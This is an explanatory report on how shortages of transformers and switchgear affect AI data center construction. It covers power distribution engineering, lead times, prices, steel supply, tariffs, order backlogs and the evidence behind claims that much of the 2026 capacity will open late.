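# Transformer and switchgear shortages and the delay of AI data centers

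## What transformers and switchgear do in a data center's power supply

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. Switchgear routes that current and cuts it off when there is a fault. A data center needs both to draw power from the grid, so a finished building full of AI chips cannot operate until crews install this equipment and energize it, which means putting power through it for the first time.

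AI has increased both the size of the equipment data centers need and the urgency of getting it. In *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024) report that the largest operators' buildings draw 40 to 100 megawatts (MW) each, and their campuses draw several hundred. They estimate that a 300 MW campus uses as much electricity in a year as about 200,000 American households. Sites of that size connect to the transmission grid through large transformers of the kind utilities also need. Since about 2022, the lead time for the largest units (from firm order to delivery) has often been two years or more.

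### Why the voltage has to change

The power a line delivers equals its voltage times its current, and the power it loses as heat equals the current squared times the wire's resistance (I²R). Raising the voltage delivers the same power with less current, and so with much less loss. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives the example of a server rack, where going from 12 volts to 48 cuts the current to a quarter and the loss to a sixteenth. Transmission lines run at hundreds of thousands of volts for the same reason.

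Chips, however, run on roughly one volt, and high voltage near a building is dangerous and needs heavy insulation. Designers therefore keep the voltage high for as long as they can and lower it in stages close to the load. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes this as a cascade in which voltage falls and current rises at each step.

Transformers do most of the stepping down. Each has two coils of copper wire, called windings, on a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first winding produces a magnetic field that never stops changing. The core carries this field through the second winding, where it induces a voltage in every turn of wire. Since each turn on either side has the same voltage across it, the ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the turns:

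V₁ / V₂ = N₁ / N₂

A pair of transformer windings that lowers the voltage from 230 kilovolts (kV) to 34.5 kV has about 6.7 turns on the high-voltage side for every turn on the low-voltage side. Almost no power is lost, so the current rises by about the same factor. Grid transformers use three such pairs, and how engineers connect them can change the overall voltage ratio by a factor of √3. The core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel that few mills produce. Its aligned crystals keep energy losses low.

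Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is voltage times current. Useful power, measured in megawatts, is slightly lower, and its ratio to the MVA figure is called the power factor. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the typical gap at 5% and say that data center operators often allow for 10%.

### From the transmission line to the server

The power supply begins at a transmission line, commonly at 138, 230 or 345 kV in the United States. The first device on it is a high-voltage circuit breaker. Small instrument transformers measure the current, and if a short circuit pushes it past a set limit, a protective relay trips the breaker, which pulls its contacts apart. The Texas utility Oncor's rules for large customers, *Facility Interconnection Requirements for Points of Delivery at Transmission Voltages* (2023), require a substation close to the line to have two independent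 fault-sensing systems, a main device that disconnects within six cycles (a tenth of a second) and a backup that visibly isolates the fault within five seconds.

Without that breaker, a fault on the campus could disrupt the supply to everyone else on the line, a risk utilities do not accept. CenterPoint Energy's *Specification for Customer-Owned Substation Design* (2026) forbids the Houston utility's customers to leave any live line, busbar or transformer unprotected, and the utility reserves the right to refuse to energize a substation that does not meet its requirements. It also requires loads of 75 MW or more to use a "ring bus" or "breaker-and-a-half" layout, both of which allow one breaker to be out of service without cutting off the site.

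The substation transformer then lowers transmission voltage to a medium voltage, typically between 11 and 34.5 kV. No other equipment on the campus can take power directly from the transmission line, so without this transformer the whole site has no power, even if everything else is finished. A small data center can avoid the problem by taking medium-voltage power from an existing utility substation, but a large one would usually overload the transformers there.

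Medium-voltage switchgear then divides the supply among feeders, separate cables that run to different parts of the campus. It consists of factory-assembled metal cabinets that hold breakers, relays, meters and switches. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), a planning method from Argonne National Laboratory, gives each block of computing its own feeder. Operators can then isolate one block for repair, or switch on the first blocks while builders finish the others. Without switchgear, operators could not safely send power from the substation to the halls, and a single damaged cable would force them to shut down everything.

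Each feeder ends at a padmount transformer, a ground-level unit beside the building that lowers medium voltage to the 415 or 480 volts used indoors. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say these transformers are usually 2.5 or 3 MVA. They describe a Microsoft building of about 48 MW with five halls of four blocks each, where every block has its own transformer and generator. One late transformer would leave only its own block without power, or about a twentieth of such a building.

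Low-voltage switchgear receives several thousand amperes from the padmount transformer and splits the current between the servers and the cooling plant. It often contains the automatic transfer switch, which moves the load to a backup generator when the grid supply fails. Even after power reaches the hall, the servers and cooling plant cannot use it safely until this switchgear is installed.

The generator needs about a minute to start and reach full output. Servers can't stay on that long without power, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of batteries and power electronics, takes over within about ten milliseconds. It usually holds enough charge for five to ten minutes. A site without backup could still run, but every disturbance on the grid would reach the servers. Standby generators can't substitute for a missing substation, because operators commonly store only enough fuel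 for 24 to 48 hours at full load. From the UPS, power passes through distribution units to the racks, where power supplies convert it to direct current at around 50 volts.

The part of this path inside the building is changing. A rack that draws 1 MW would need about 20,000 amperes on a 48-volt bus, according to *From Grid to Chip*, and conductors large enough to carry that current hardly fit in the rack. Vertiv (2025), a power equipment maker, compares the conventional layout with several that distribute direct current at 800 volts. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) lays out a sequence of stages that ends with the solid-state transformer, which would use power electronics to convert medium-voltage alternating current directly into direct current for the racks. It would replace the padmount transformer, but the substation transformer further upstream would remain.

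### A 300 MW campus in numbers

The following example is illustrative and describes no particular site. Suppose a campus draws 300 MW in all, cooling included, at a power factor of 0.95. It needs 300 / 0.95, or about 316 MVA. Large supplies use three conductors whose currents rise and fall in turn, and the current in each is

I = S / (√3 · V)

where S is the load in volt-amperes and V the voltage between conductors.

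| Part of the path | Voltage | Current for the whole campus | Loss in a wire of the same resistance (230 kV = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission supply | 230 kV | about 790 amperes | 1 |
| Campus distribution | 34.5 kV | about 5,300 amperes | about 44 |
| Inside the halls | 480 V | about 380,000 amperes | about 230,000 |

Carrying 380,000 amperes across a campus is impractical, so the last step down in voltage happens next to each hall. The load has already been divided by that point, and a 3 MVA padmount transformer delivers about 3,600 amperes over a short distance. A 316 MVA load needs at least 106 of these transformers, not counting spares.

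Upstream, four 120 MVA substation transformers would be enough. Any three supply 360 MVA, so the campus can lose one and keep running, an arrangement engineers call N+1. If one of the four is delivered late, the campus can still reach full load, but without a spare. If two are late, the remaining 240 MVA supports about 228 MW, or 114 MW if the operator keeps one transformer as a spare.

Real designs tend to include more capacity. For every 100 MW of computing load, plus the cooling it needs, Challa and colleagues allow about 150 MVA of transformers, supplied by three 50 MVA units with a fourth as a spare. They also include 40 medium-to-low-voltage transformers, one for each 2.5 MW block. At that rate, 300 MW of computing needs twelve 50 MVA units, including spares, and 120 of the smaller ones. Transformer size affects procurement because the industry generally classes units of 100 MVA or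 more as large power transformers. Developers can avoid that class by using smaller units, but these need more land, foundations and high-voltage connections. Larger campuses need large power transformers even with this approach. For 500 MW of computing, the same method adds four 250 MVA transformers between the grid and the 50 MVA units.

### Who buys which equipment

Ownership changes at what Oncor calls the point of delivery, where the utility's conductors meet the customer's. The utility buys the equipment upstream of that point, and the developer buys the rest. The voltage at which the utility delivers power therefore determines which of them has to obtain a substation transformer.

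In Houston, CenterPoint requires a customer that takes 138 kV service to provide the substation, including labor and equipment. Because the substation becomes part of the transmission network, the customer's breakers may carry current bound for other places. CenterPoint wants any part that can carry this current to be rated for at least 4,000 amperes. Oncor instead keeps ownership of all equipment in the path of such current.

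In a case in Stafford County, Virginia, the utility is the buyer. Dominion, the local utility, told the Virginia State Corporation Commission that connecting a planned data center to either of the two nearest substations would overload their transformers. It proposed a new substation to step 230 kV down to 34.5 kV, with about 2.5 miles of new line. The commission's *Final Order* (2025) approved the project at an estimated $50.5 million, including $16.4 million for the substation, and set a service date of July 2027. In another Dominion case, for a load that would reach 300 MW, the commission considered a switching station with four 230 kV breakers and two 230 kV delivery points. The utility's station in that case only switches the power, which is stepped down to medium voltage beyond the station.

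The developer may well pay for the substation even if the utility owns it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that where no suitable substation exists, the operator either builds one or funds the utility to build it. This choice affects who controls the timing. A developer that buys its own transformers can order them before the rest of the design is settled, while one that relies on the utility has to wait for the utility to start purchasing. Oncor, for example, accepts no obligation to begin design or buy materials until both sides have signed contracts.

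On the campus, the developer normally buys the medium-voltage switchgear, padmount transformers, low-voltage switchgear and backup supply. If it also builds a power plant on the site, it may need a generator step-up transformer, which raises the plant's output to transmission voltage.

### Why large units are custom-built

Manufacturers build substation transformers to order because each has to match its site. Oncor asks customers for the voltages, winding connections, capacity and impedance of every transformer they propose. Impedance, the transformer's opposition to current, limits how much current can flow into a short circuit, so engineers consider it when they choose the breakers downstream. If a replacement transformer has a different impedance, they have to check those breakers again. The insulation also has to suit the system's voltage. CenterPoint requires the windings on its 138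 kV system to survive a lightning-like surge of 550 kV, and higher-voltage systems generally require windings that can survive larger surges.

*Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Department of Energy presentation, puts average production of large power transformers at about 1.3 units per design. Most have no identical counterpart, so a buyer whose unit fails or arrives late can rarely borrow one. They are also hard to move. The largest weigh around 400 tons, roughly as much as a loaded Boeing 747, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026), although a 120 MVA unit is much lighter.

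Padmount transformers are closer to a catalog product. Data center designers size their blocks to fit equipment that many other industries already use, such as the 3 MVA transformer and the 3 MW generator, because it is cheaper and easier to get. Even so, Pereira counts more than 80,000 configurations of distribution transformer, the class that includes padmount units, and thinks this variety limits how efficiently factories can make them. Medium-voltage switchgear also has to suit the site's voltage and fault current, but factories assemble it from repeated cabinets and common parts. This difference in standardization shows in the waits, which averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear in a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for the second quarter of 2025, cited in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*.

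## Why waits lengthened and prices rose

### How long buyers have waited

In 2020, US buyers could expect a transformer within months. By 2024 they waited two to four years, according to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report to the president by executives who run infrastructure. Most of the detailed figures come from Wood Mackenzie. Its analysts Chopra and Boucher, in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, put the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. Their colleague Schwartz, in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, puts the wait for power and step-up units at about 150 weeks in 2024, three times the 2021 level.

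In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and, by an often-quoted figure, 144 weeks for step-up units. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a study made with the trade group American Clean Power, gives the fullest account and puts the wait for step-up units at 143.4 weeks. It groups transformers by type, not voltage, so each average mixes very large units with much smaller ones.

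| Equipment | 2021 | 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | about 50 weeks | about 150 weeks | 138 weeks | 128 weeks |
| Generator step-up transformers | about 50 weeks | about 150 weeks | 148 weeks | 143 weeks |
| Substation transformers | no separate figure | 80 to 210 weeks (range shared with step-up units) | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Three-phase padmount transformers | no figure | about 75 weeks (all padmounts) | 30 weeks | 46 weeks |
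| High-voltage breakers | no figure | 6 months to 5.5 years (range) | no figure | no figure |
| Switchgear (voltage not given) | no figure | no figure | 47 weeks | 44 weeks |

The breaker range is the weakest entry because it comes from a market research firm's guide. Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times* gives lead times of six months to four and a half years for breakers below 245 kV, and one to five and a half years for those at 345 kV and above.

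Few new averages for transformer waits are available for 2026. In July 2026, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* still gave a year-old figure of 128 weeks. In November, the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gave two and a half years, which is about the same. Wood Mackenzie's Ben Boucher told Channel Dive, a trade publication, that large power transformers take up to three years. The Next Web reports that some switchgear suppliers have sold their output through 2028.

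The press also reports longer waits, but these are extremes. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* cites the consultancy PwC's figure of up to four years for high-capacity units. In *Making the connection*, a Wood Mackenzie article that preceded the study of the same name, Zhou and Thomas report that the average wait for large units was close to three years, though some buyers had faced waits of four to five. The advisory council traced a five-year wait to a single US factory.

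The Next Web's figure of 24 to 30 months for large units before the boom is probably wrong. It would mean that waits have barely changed, and Virtue Market Research's figure of 24 to 30 *weeks* for 2019 fits much better with Wood Mackenzie's 50 weeks in 2021.

Waits have eased most for the small transformers that hang on utility poles. Schwartz explains that utilities stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023 and then ordered fewer. *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (Cuthrell, 2025) reports that waits for distribution transformers as a whole fell from a peak above 100 weeks in 2023 to about 30 weeks in 2025. But the average wait for the three-phase padmount units that data centers use then rose by 16 weeks in a single quarter.

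Patrick Tarver, a broker who earns a margin on transformer sales, told POWER that there is no shortage. Tarver offers a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months and blames utilities' approved-vendor lists for excluding faster suppliers. The full wait is longer than that, because the 12 to 14 months start only once the buyer has approved the engineering drawings. Still, a buyer with flexible requirements may well wait less than average.

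### How much prices rose

The widely repeated figure of a nearly 80% price increase since 2019 is another Wood Mackenzie estimate, and it doesn't apply to every class of transformer. In *Transformer troubles*, Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske give increases of 77% for power transformers, 45% for step-up units and 78 to 95% for distribution transformers. Zhou and Thomas report that the price of one model, a 211 MVA step-up unit, rose from $1.9 million in 2019 to almost $3 million in 2024. According to Wood Mackenzie, prices rose 50% for medium-voltage switchgear and 47% for circuit breakers between January 2021 and March 2025.

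The US producer price index, a separate source, agrees well with Wood Mackenzie's figures. The advisory council used the version published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and found that transformer prices were 80% higher in 2024 than at the start of the pandemic. But the index tracks what American factories charge, and most large power transformers are imported, so it is better evidence about the prices of distribution transformers.

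Materials explain part of the rise. Chopra and Boucher report that the price of grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES) roughly doubled after January 2020, while copper rose about 50%. The steel price later fell by 60 to 70%, according to Zhou and Thomas, yet transformers didn't get cheaper. Schwartz argues that manufacturers could charge more because buyers had no alternative, and reports that margins on power transformers quadrupled after 2020, to about 20% of the unit's price. If the price rose from 100 to 172 over that time, the margin rose from roughly 9 to 34, which accounts for a little over a third of the increase.

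Even a signed order may not fix the price. The American Public Power Association quotes Boucher as saying that some manufacturers have demanded 20% more from customers with year-old purchase orders to keep the delivery date. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, have paid because opening late would cost them more.

### Where the demand came from

Wood Mackenzie estimates that US demand for step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025. Its 2025 study gives increases of 116% for power transformers and 91% for substation transformers. Several outlets, including POWER and ESS News, report the 116% figure as the increase for substation transformers.

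Demand for step-up transformers grew fastest because every new power plant that feeds the transmission grid needs one, and developers were building many solar and wind plants. Annual solar installations rose by at least 400% over the same years. Solar also needs more transformer capacity than conventional generation to deliver the same energy. The advisory council compares a 1,000 MW conventional plant running at 90% of capacity with solar farms that average 18%. Matching the conventional plant's yearly output takes 5,000 MW of solar panels, and the transformers have to be sized for that peak output.

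Utilities were also replacing old equipment. According to the council, large power transformers in service are 38 years old on average, which is near or past their design life. About 40 million distribution transformers are more than 33 years old. Storms destroyed others, and Zhou and Thomas found that utilities spent 39% more on transformers in the three months after a major storm than in the three months before. Electric cars, heat pumps and new factories added to the load, and US electricity demand grew 7% between 2019 and 2024 after a decade of slight decline.

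Data centers bought under 2% of US electrical equipment in 2020, according to Wood Mackenzie's *The US data centre electrical equipment market*, a forecast from April 2026. Their share could reach 40% by 2030 if manufacturers and developers overcome the current bottlenecks, according to the American Public Power Association's summary. Hyperscalers would buy 9,395 padmount transformers in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025, and 4,698 units of medium-voltage switchgear, up from 786.

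All of these items grow by the same factor, just under six. That suggests the forecasters assumed a fixed amount of each item per unit of computing capacity, so the totals are only as reliable as the capacity forecast. Developers are still seeking power for about 600 gigawatts (GW) of the data center projects that Wood Mackenzie tracks, compared with 183 GW that have signed agreements, and the firm expects some never to go ahead.

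The timing shows that AI did not start the shortage. Average waits for power and step-up transformers had passed 100 weeks by 2023, as Cuthrell reports. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late for AI construction to have caused those waits. Purchase quantities also suggest that the shortage had another cause. Wood Mackenzie put the 2025 shortage of three-phase padmount transformers at about 27,500 units, more than seventeen times what hyperscalers bought that year. The comparison is rough because hyperscale units are larger than most and other data center companies also buy these transformers.

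Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of padmount transformers to grow to about 43,700 units by 2030, and the projected rise in hyperscale purchases equals almost half of that increase. It expects the shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from over 700 units to 140 over the same period, as federal support for renewables declines and new factories open. Data centers are therefore better described as prolonging the shortage, especially for the equipment closest to their buildings.

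### Why factories could not keep up

Building a large transformer is slow and partly manual. Workers cut electrical steel into thin sheets and stack them to form the core. Winders wrap paper-insulated copper conductor into coils, often by hand on the largest units, and a misplaced turn can ruin a coil. The assembled core and coils then spend days in a heated vacuum chamber, because moisture left in the paper would weaken the insulation. A crew lowers the assembly into a steel tank, fits the external connections and fills the tank with oil. Finally, engineers test the unit at voltages well above normal, including surges that imitate lightning. If it fails, the factory has to reopen it while other orders wait for the same chambers and test bays.

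One missing component can hold up an entire unit. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through the tank wall. Thomas and colleagues describe copper windings as another possible bottleneck because few suppliers make them to the required specifications.

Manufacturers also say labor is one of their largest obstacles. The advisory council reports that training is demanding, working conditions put people off, and some plants are in rural areas with few potential recruits. A factory with spare floor space therefore can't always find the workers to add a shift.

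Thomas and colleagues estimate that imports provide 80% of power transformers and 50% of distribution transformers in the United States. Mexico accounts for 34% of transformer imports by value, according to the Climate Leadership Council. American buyers compete with utilities elsewhere for foreign production, and most US utilities don't buy under long-term contracts. Several manufacturers told the advisory council that European utilities had already reserved much of the manufacturers' capacity through commitments of five to ten years.

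Manufacturers were slow to build new factories despite high prices, partly because those that expanded during the housing bubble of 2004 to 2007 suffered badly in the crash of 2008. Chopra and Boucher add that a transformer plant can take decades to break even, while a company with a full order book and high margins earns well without building one. Boucher told Channel Dive that some manufacturers now wonder whether data centers are another bubble. Many have since announced new plants, but a plant approved in 2024 or 2025 adds little output before 2027.

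### The steel in the core

The magnetic field in a transformer's core reverses 120 times a second on a 60-hertz grid, and each reversal wastes some energy as heat. Pure iron wastes little energy this way but is too soft to make a stable core, according to Hackaday's *Electrical Steel* (2024). Steelmakers therefore add about 3% silicon to make an alloy that is both strong and easy to magnetize. The silicon also raises the steel's electrical resistance, which limits stray currents.

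Aligning the crystals is the difficult part. The mill rolls the steel to a thickness of 0.2 to 0.3 millimeters and removes nearly all of its carbon. It then heats the coils for days at around 1,200°C. Tiny particles in the steel hold back most crystals while those with the right orientation grow and absorb their neighbors. Small errors in chemistry, rolling or temperature spoil the alignment. The process needs furnaces and experience that ordinary steelmaking doesn't, and the market is small, so few companies have found it worth the investment.

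Several US companies once made GOES. By December 2019 only AK Steel was left, and it was ready to close its electrical steel plant, Butler Works in Pennsylvania. That account comes from Lourenco Goncalves, chief executive of Cleveland-Cliffs, which bought AK Steel in March 2020 and kept the plant open. In S&P Global's *US electrical steel output vital to infrastructure plans* (2021), Goncalves blamed South Korean and Japanese mills for driving out American producers one after another by selling steel below its full cost. He was asking for import restrictions at the time, so he had a reason to stress that cause. But the business was certainly weak. A Commerce Department report that year warned that the company might close two unprofitable mills, according to Transformer Technology's *US warns lack of transformer steel would threaten national security* (2021).

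McCormick (2026) reports in *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential* that Butler Works was still the only US producer of grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES) in August 2026. The plant has since secured money to expand, but whether it makes the right product is disputed. In *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, an article for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research center, Alimento (2026) argues that a modern grid needs more modern electrical steel and counts GOES among the chief bottlenecks.

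Cleveland-Cliffs does sell an advanced grade. Its July 2025 brochure, *TRAN-COR X*, describes a high-permeability steel, which magnetizes more easily than conventional GOES, and calls it suitable for large power transformers. A laser scores the steel's surface, dividing its magnetic regions into smaller ones, which reduces losses further. Under a strong field at 60 hertz, the typical loss is 1.10 watts per kilogram for sheet 0.27 millimeters thick and 0.89 watts per kilogram for sheet 0.20 millimeters thick. In a 100-ton core, the thinner sheet would reduce losses by about 20 kilowatts, continuously, for decades.

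The brochure shows that the company offers such steel, but it doesn't give the tonnage or price, which would determine whether American transformer factories can rely on Butler for their largest units. Many manufacturers already buy steel or finished cores abroad.

Federal efficiency rules have added to the uncertainty about which steel to invest in. The Department of Energy's original proposal would have pushed nearly 95% of distribution transformers toward amorphous steel, which needs its own production lines. According to Schwartz, the final rule of April 2024 let about 75% of the market stay with grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES). The department was reconsidering that rule in August 2026.

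### Tariffs

A steel tariff first changed this trade in 2018. It made grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES) 25% more expensive to import, but not transformer cores made from it in Canada and Mexico, so manufacturers imported cores instead. Monthly core imports grew from $10 million in 2018 to more than $40 million in 2025, according to Cuthrell.

President Trump renewed the steel and aluminum tariffs in February 2025, raised them to 50% in June and added a 50% tariff on copper in July. A proclamation of April 2, 2026 reorganized these tariffs, according to *President Trump Makes Major Changes to Section 232 Tariffs* (2026) by the law firm Thompson Hine. Products made almost wholly of these metals are taxed at 50% of their full value, and other products that contain a lot of metal are generally taxed at 25%. Electrical grid equipment on a special list is taxed at 15%, or 10% if the metal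 in it is American. White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs* notes that the 15% rate rises to 25% on January 1, 2028, which gives buyers a reason to take delivery before then.

These rates raise costs for domestic factories as well as importers. Wood Mackenzie modeled the price of a 20 MVA step-up transformer built in the United States under the August 2025 tariffs. The price rose from $1.28 million to $1.41 million with imported GOES, but only to $1.36 million with an imported core. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to move core-making abroad, although the tariffs were meant to protect American steel.

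Tariffs and import restrictions are still changing. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs* that the department was planning in July 2026 to extend the copper tariffs to more products. In August the president declared an emergency and moved to block some foreign-made grid equipment. Manufacturers told Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, that they needed more clarity about what the move covered. AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026) describes further duties that the administration proposed in November. Factories need years to respond to such changes, but manufacturers and buyers have to agree on prices when orders are placed.

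### How a queue grows, and how much of it is real

A factory's wait is roughly its backlog divided by its yearly output. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and begins with 100 on order, a wait of one year. If customers order 140 a year, the backlog grows by 40 annually. After three years it stands at 220:

wait = 220 / 100 = 2.2 years

A moderate excess of orders can therefore more than double the wait. If orders then fall back to 100 a year, the factory keeps pace, but the wait stays at 2.2 years unless the factory makes more than customers order or customers cancel.

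Some of those 220 orders may be duplicates, because a developer who fears a late delivery can order from two manufacturers and cancel one order later. If a fifth of the backlog consists of duplicates, the manufacturer will build only 176 transformers, and the true wait is 176 / 100, or about 1.8 years. Until the duplicates are canceled, however, the manufacturer will quote 2.2 years, and other buyers will plan around that figure and perhaps order early themselves.

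There is good evidence that buyers order early. ESS News reports that some pay a premium for factory slots before choosing a site, and The Next Web reports that utilities reserve slots long before a project is approved. The evidence for double-ordering is weaker. The Next Web cites analysts who think it may have inflated the backlog, but gives no estimate of how much, so the one-fifth figure in the example is an assumption.

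Wood Mackenzie's figures give some reason to suspect that buyers placed duplicate orders and later cancelled them. Its 2025 study put demand for power transformers 39% above supply. By the formula above, that gap should lengthen the wait by about 20 weeks a year, yet the average fell by 10 weeks in one quarter. Cancelled duplicates could explain the drop, but so could new output or a change in the mix of orders. Only the manufacturers' order books could show how many duplicates were cancelled.

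## How much AI data center capacity has been delayed

A lot of data center capacity opens later than its developers announced, but the published counts don't separate delays caused by waits for transformers or switchgear from other delays. The most quoted estimate, that up to half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late, covers all causes.

### How a late transformer becomes a late opening

Builders carry out the large tasks of a data center project in parallel, so the site opens when the slowest one ends:

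opening = latest of (building finished, grid connection ready, equipment installed and tested)

Suppose a data center takes 24 months to build, and its substation transformer takes 4 months to install and test. If the developer orders the transformer at groundbreaking and waits the 2025 average of 128 weeks (29.4 months), the site can draw power after 33.4 months, and the finished building stands idle for about 9 months. Ordering the transformer about 10 months before groundbreaking would remove the delay. Finishing the building in 18 months would not open the site any sooner, because the building would then stand idle for about 15 months.

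A late transformer can also cause no delay. If the utility needs 48 months to build the power line, receiving the transformer immediately instead of after 33 months would not open the site sooner. Attributing a delay to equipment requires knowing that everything else was ready.

Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* puts electrical infrastructure at under 10% of a data center's cost, but its effect on the schedule is larger than that share suggests.

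### The claim that half of 2026's capacity would be late

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), from the market intelligence firm Sightline Climate, counted 777 data centers larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of these projects, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. In February, only about 5 GW of that capacity was under construction and 11 GW showed no visible progress, although such sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

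Wang's 30 to 50% range is a judgment based on the previous year's record, not a calculation from those construction figures. That year, 26% of expected capacity was delayed and another 10% of projects moved their opening dates. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) applies the 26% to the number of projects, 110 in all, rather than to capacity. The difference matters because a few very large sites make up much of the total capacity.

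These figures are global, as Sightline Climate (2026) stated when it publicized them. A Bloomberg article of April 1, 2026 gave figures for the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, the article used Sightline data to report that about 12 GW was due in the country in 2026 and that about a third of it was under construction. The article named shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries as a major reason for the setbacks. The global and US figures are consistent if about 4 of the 5 GW under construction worldwide was in the United States, and Latitude Media says that most of it was.

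The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Wang had said that 30 to 50% of planned global capacity was unlikely to open before the end of 2026, which means late but not necessarily canceled. The trade blog webhosting.today changed this to a prediction that 30 to 50% of large US data centers would be delayed or canceled because of power transformers. By July, The Next Web was citing analyses in which up to half of planned US projects had already been delayed or canceled.

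The lack of construction doesn't show that a transformer was missing. A developer can pour foundations while a transformer is on order, so a site held up by equipment alone would often have a nearly finished building. An empty field more often suggests that the developer lacks a permit, a tenant, financing or an agreement with the utility. Some developers postpone groundbreaking until their equipment has a delivery date, so transformers may be holding up a few of the empty sites, but satellite images can't show which ones. According to Latitude Media, Sightline attributed the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Developers had not disclosed how a quarter of the projects due in 2026 would get power.

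The construction count also looks too low. If sites take at least a year to build, none of the 11 GW not yet under construction in February would open by December. That would make 69% of the 2026 capacity late, well above Wang's range. Yet Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Wang said 2026 was on track to beat 2025, when nearly 6 GW opened. Sightline's database starts with projects announced in 2024, so it may leave out older campuses that are still adding buildings.

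Even if half of the 16 GW were delayed, the remaining 8 GW would exceed the 2025 total by about a third. The estimate is therefore compatible with record growth, a point missing from most of the headlines.

### What later counts show

There is no full count of 2026 openings yet because the year has not ended. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026), published in July, repeats Sightline's February figures under the company's new name, Currence.

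Estimates of how much capacity is under construction conflict. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield found that US capacity under construction fell from 6.35 GW at the end of 2024 to 5.99 GW a year later, the first decline since 2020, according to webhosting.today. Another property firm, CBRE, found record construction in the first half of 2026. Atlanta alone had 2.9 GW underway, 52% more than a year before, according to Data Center Frontier's *Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*. That is more than half of what Sightline had counted for the whole world in February. In September, an investor commentary by FXStreet (2026) put capacity announced over two and a half years at 148 GW, with 20.6 GW in construction and about 12 GW running. The 12 GW covers more than one year, so it doesn't show how many sites opened on time in 2026.

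S&P Global (2026) cites forecasts that data centers' demand for utility power will grow 28% in Virginia and 36% in Texas during 2026.

Several forecasters expect about half of the announced capacity never to open. Goldman Sachs expects 50 to 60% of planned capacity to come online, according to Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026). CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!* reports that Currence expects roughly half of announced US capacity to go unbuilt. In its *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026), Rystad Energy considers more than half of the global pipeline unlikely to materialize by 2035 because of grid connection queues, equipment lead times and permitting. News reports sometimes cite these forecasts alongside the Sightline estimate, but a project that never had a tenant or a site is not meaningfully delayed.

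Developers also announced less new capacity in the last quarter of 2025. They added 25 GW to their plans, half as much as in the previous quarter, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Munis (2026).

### Projects with known delays

Few developers or utilities have publicly blamed a late opening on transformers or switchgear. The best-documented delays have other or mixed causes. Most of the detail on them comes from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

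Late equipment clearly contributed to delays at a 300 MW campus in New Jersey that DataOne is building for Nebius, a cloud company. In March 2025 DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. An executive later wrote that late deliveries from a few suppliers had extended the schedule to six months, but didn't say what they supplied. Installation then took longer than planned, and in mid-December the cooling units for the second 25 MW were still not in place. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 MW was finished in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months. Late deliveries therefore explain about two of the six or seven extra months, and the late items may not have been electrical.

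Core Scientific attributed delays at its campus in Denton, Texas, built for the cloud company CoreWeave, to permits, weather, construction and a redesign for new Nvidia hardware. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion added to Core Scientific's supply problems, but the company has not confirmed this. If they are right, long waits for new transformers would have added to the delays only if the site had no spare to replace the failed unit.

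Gas supply and permits account for the delay at Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. Its developers planned to run it on two gas-fired power plants on the site. State regulators doubted that the plants could stay under an air pollution threshold, so Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026. The fuel cells still need gas, but the pipeline that would supply it was refused permission to cross state land and then faced a full federal review. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029.

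The planned expansion of OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 GW was canceled because of disputes over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of what it needed, according to Sightline's newsletter, Powerstack. Webhosting.today lists the cancellation in an article about transformer shortages. It also lists an Amazon project in Virginia and a Google project in Indiana, which the companies withdrew because of local opposition.

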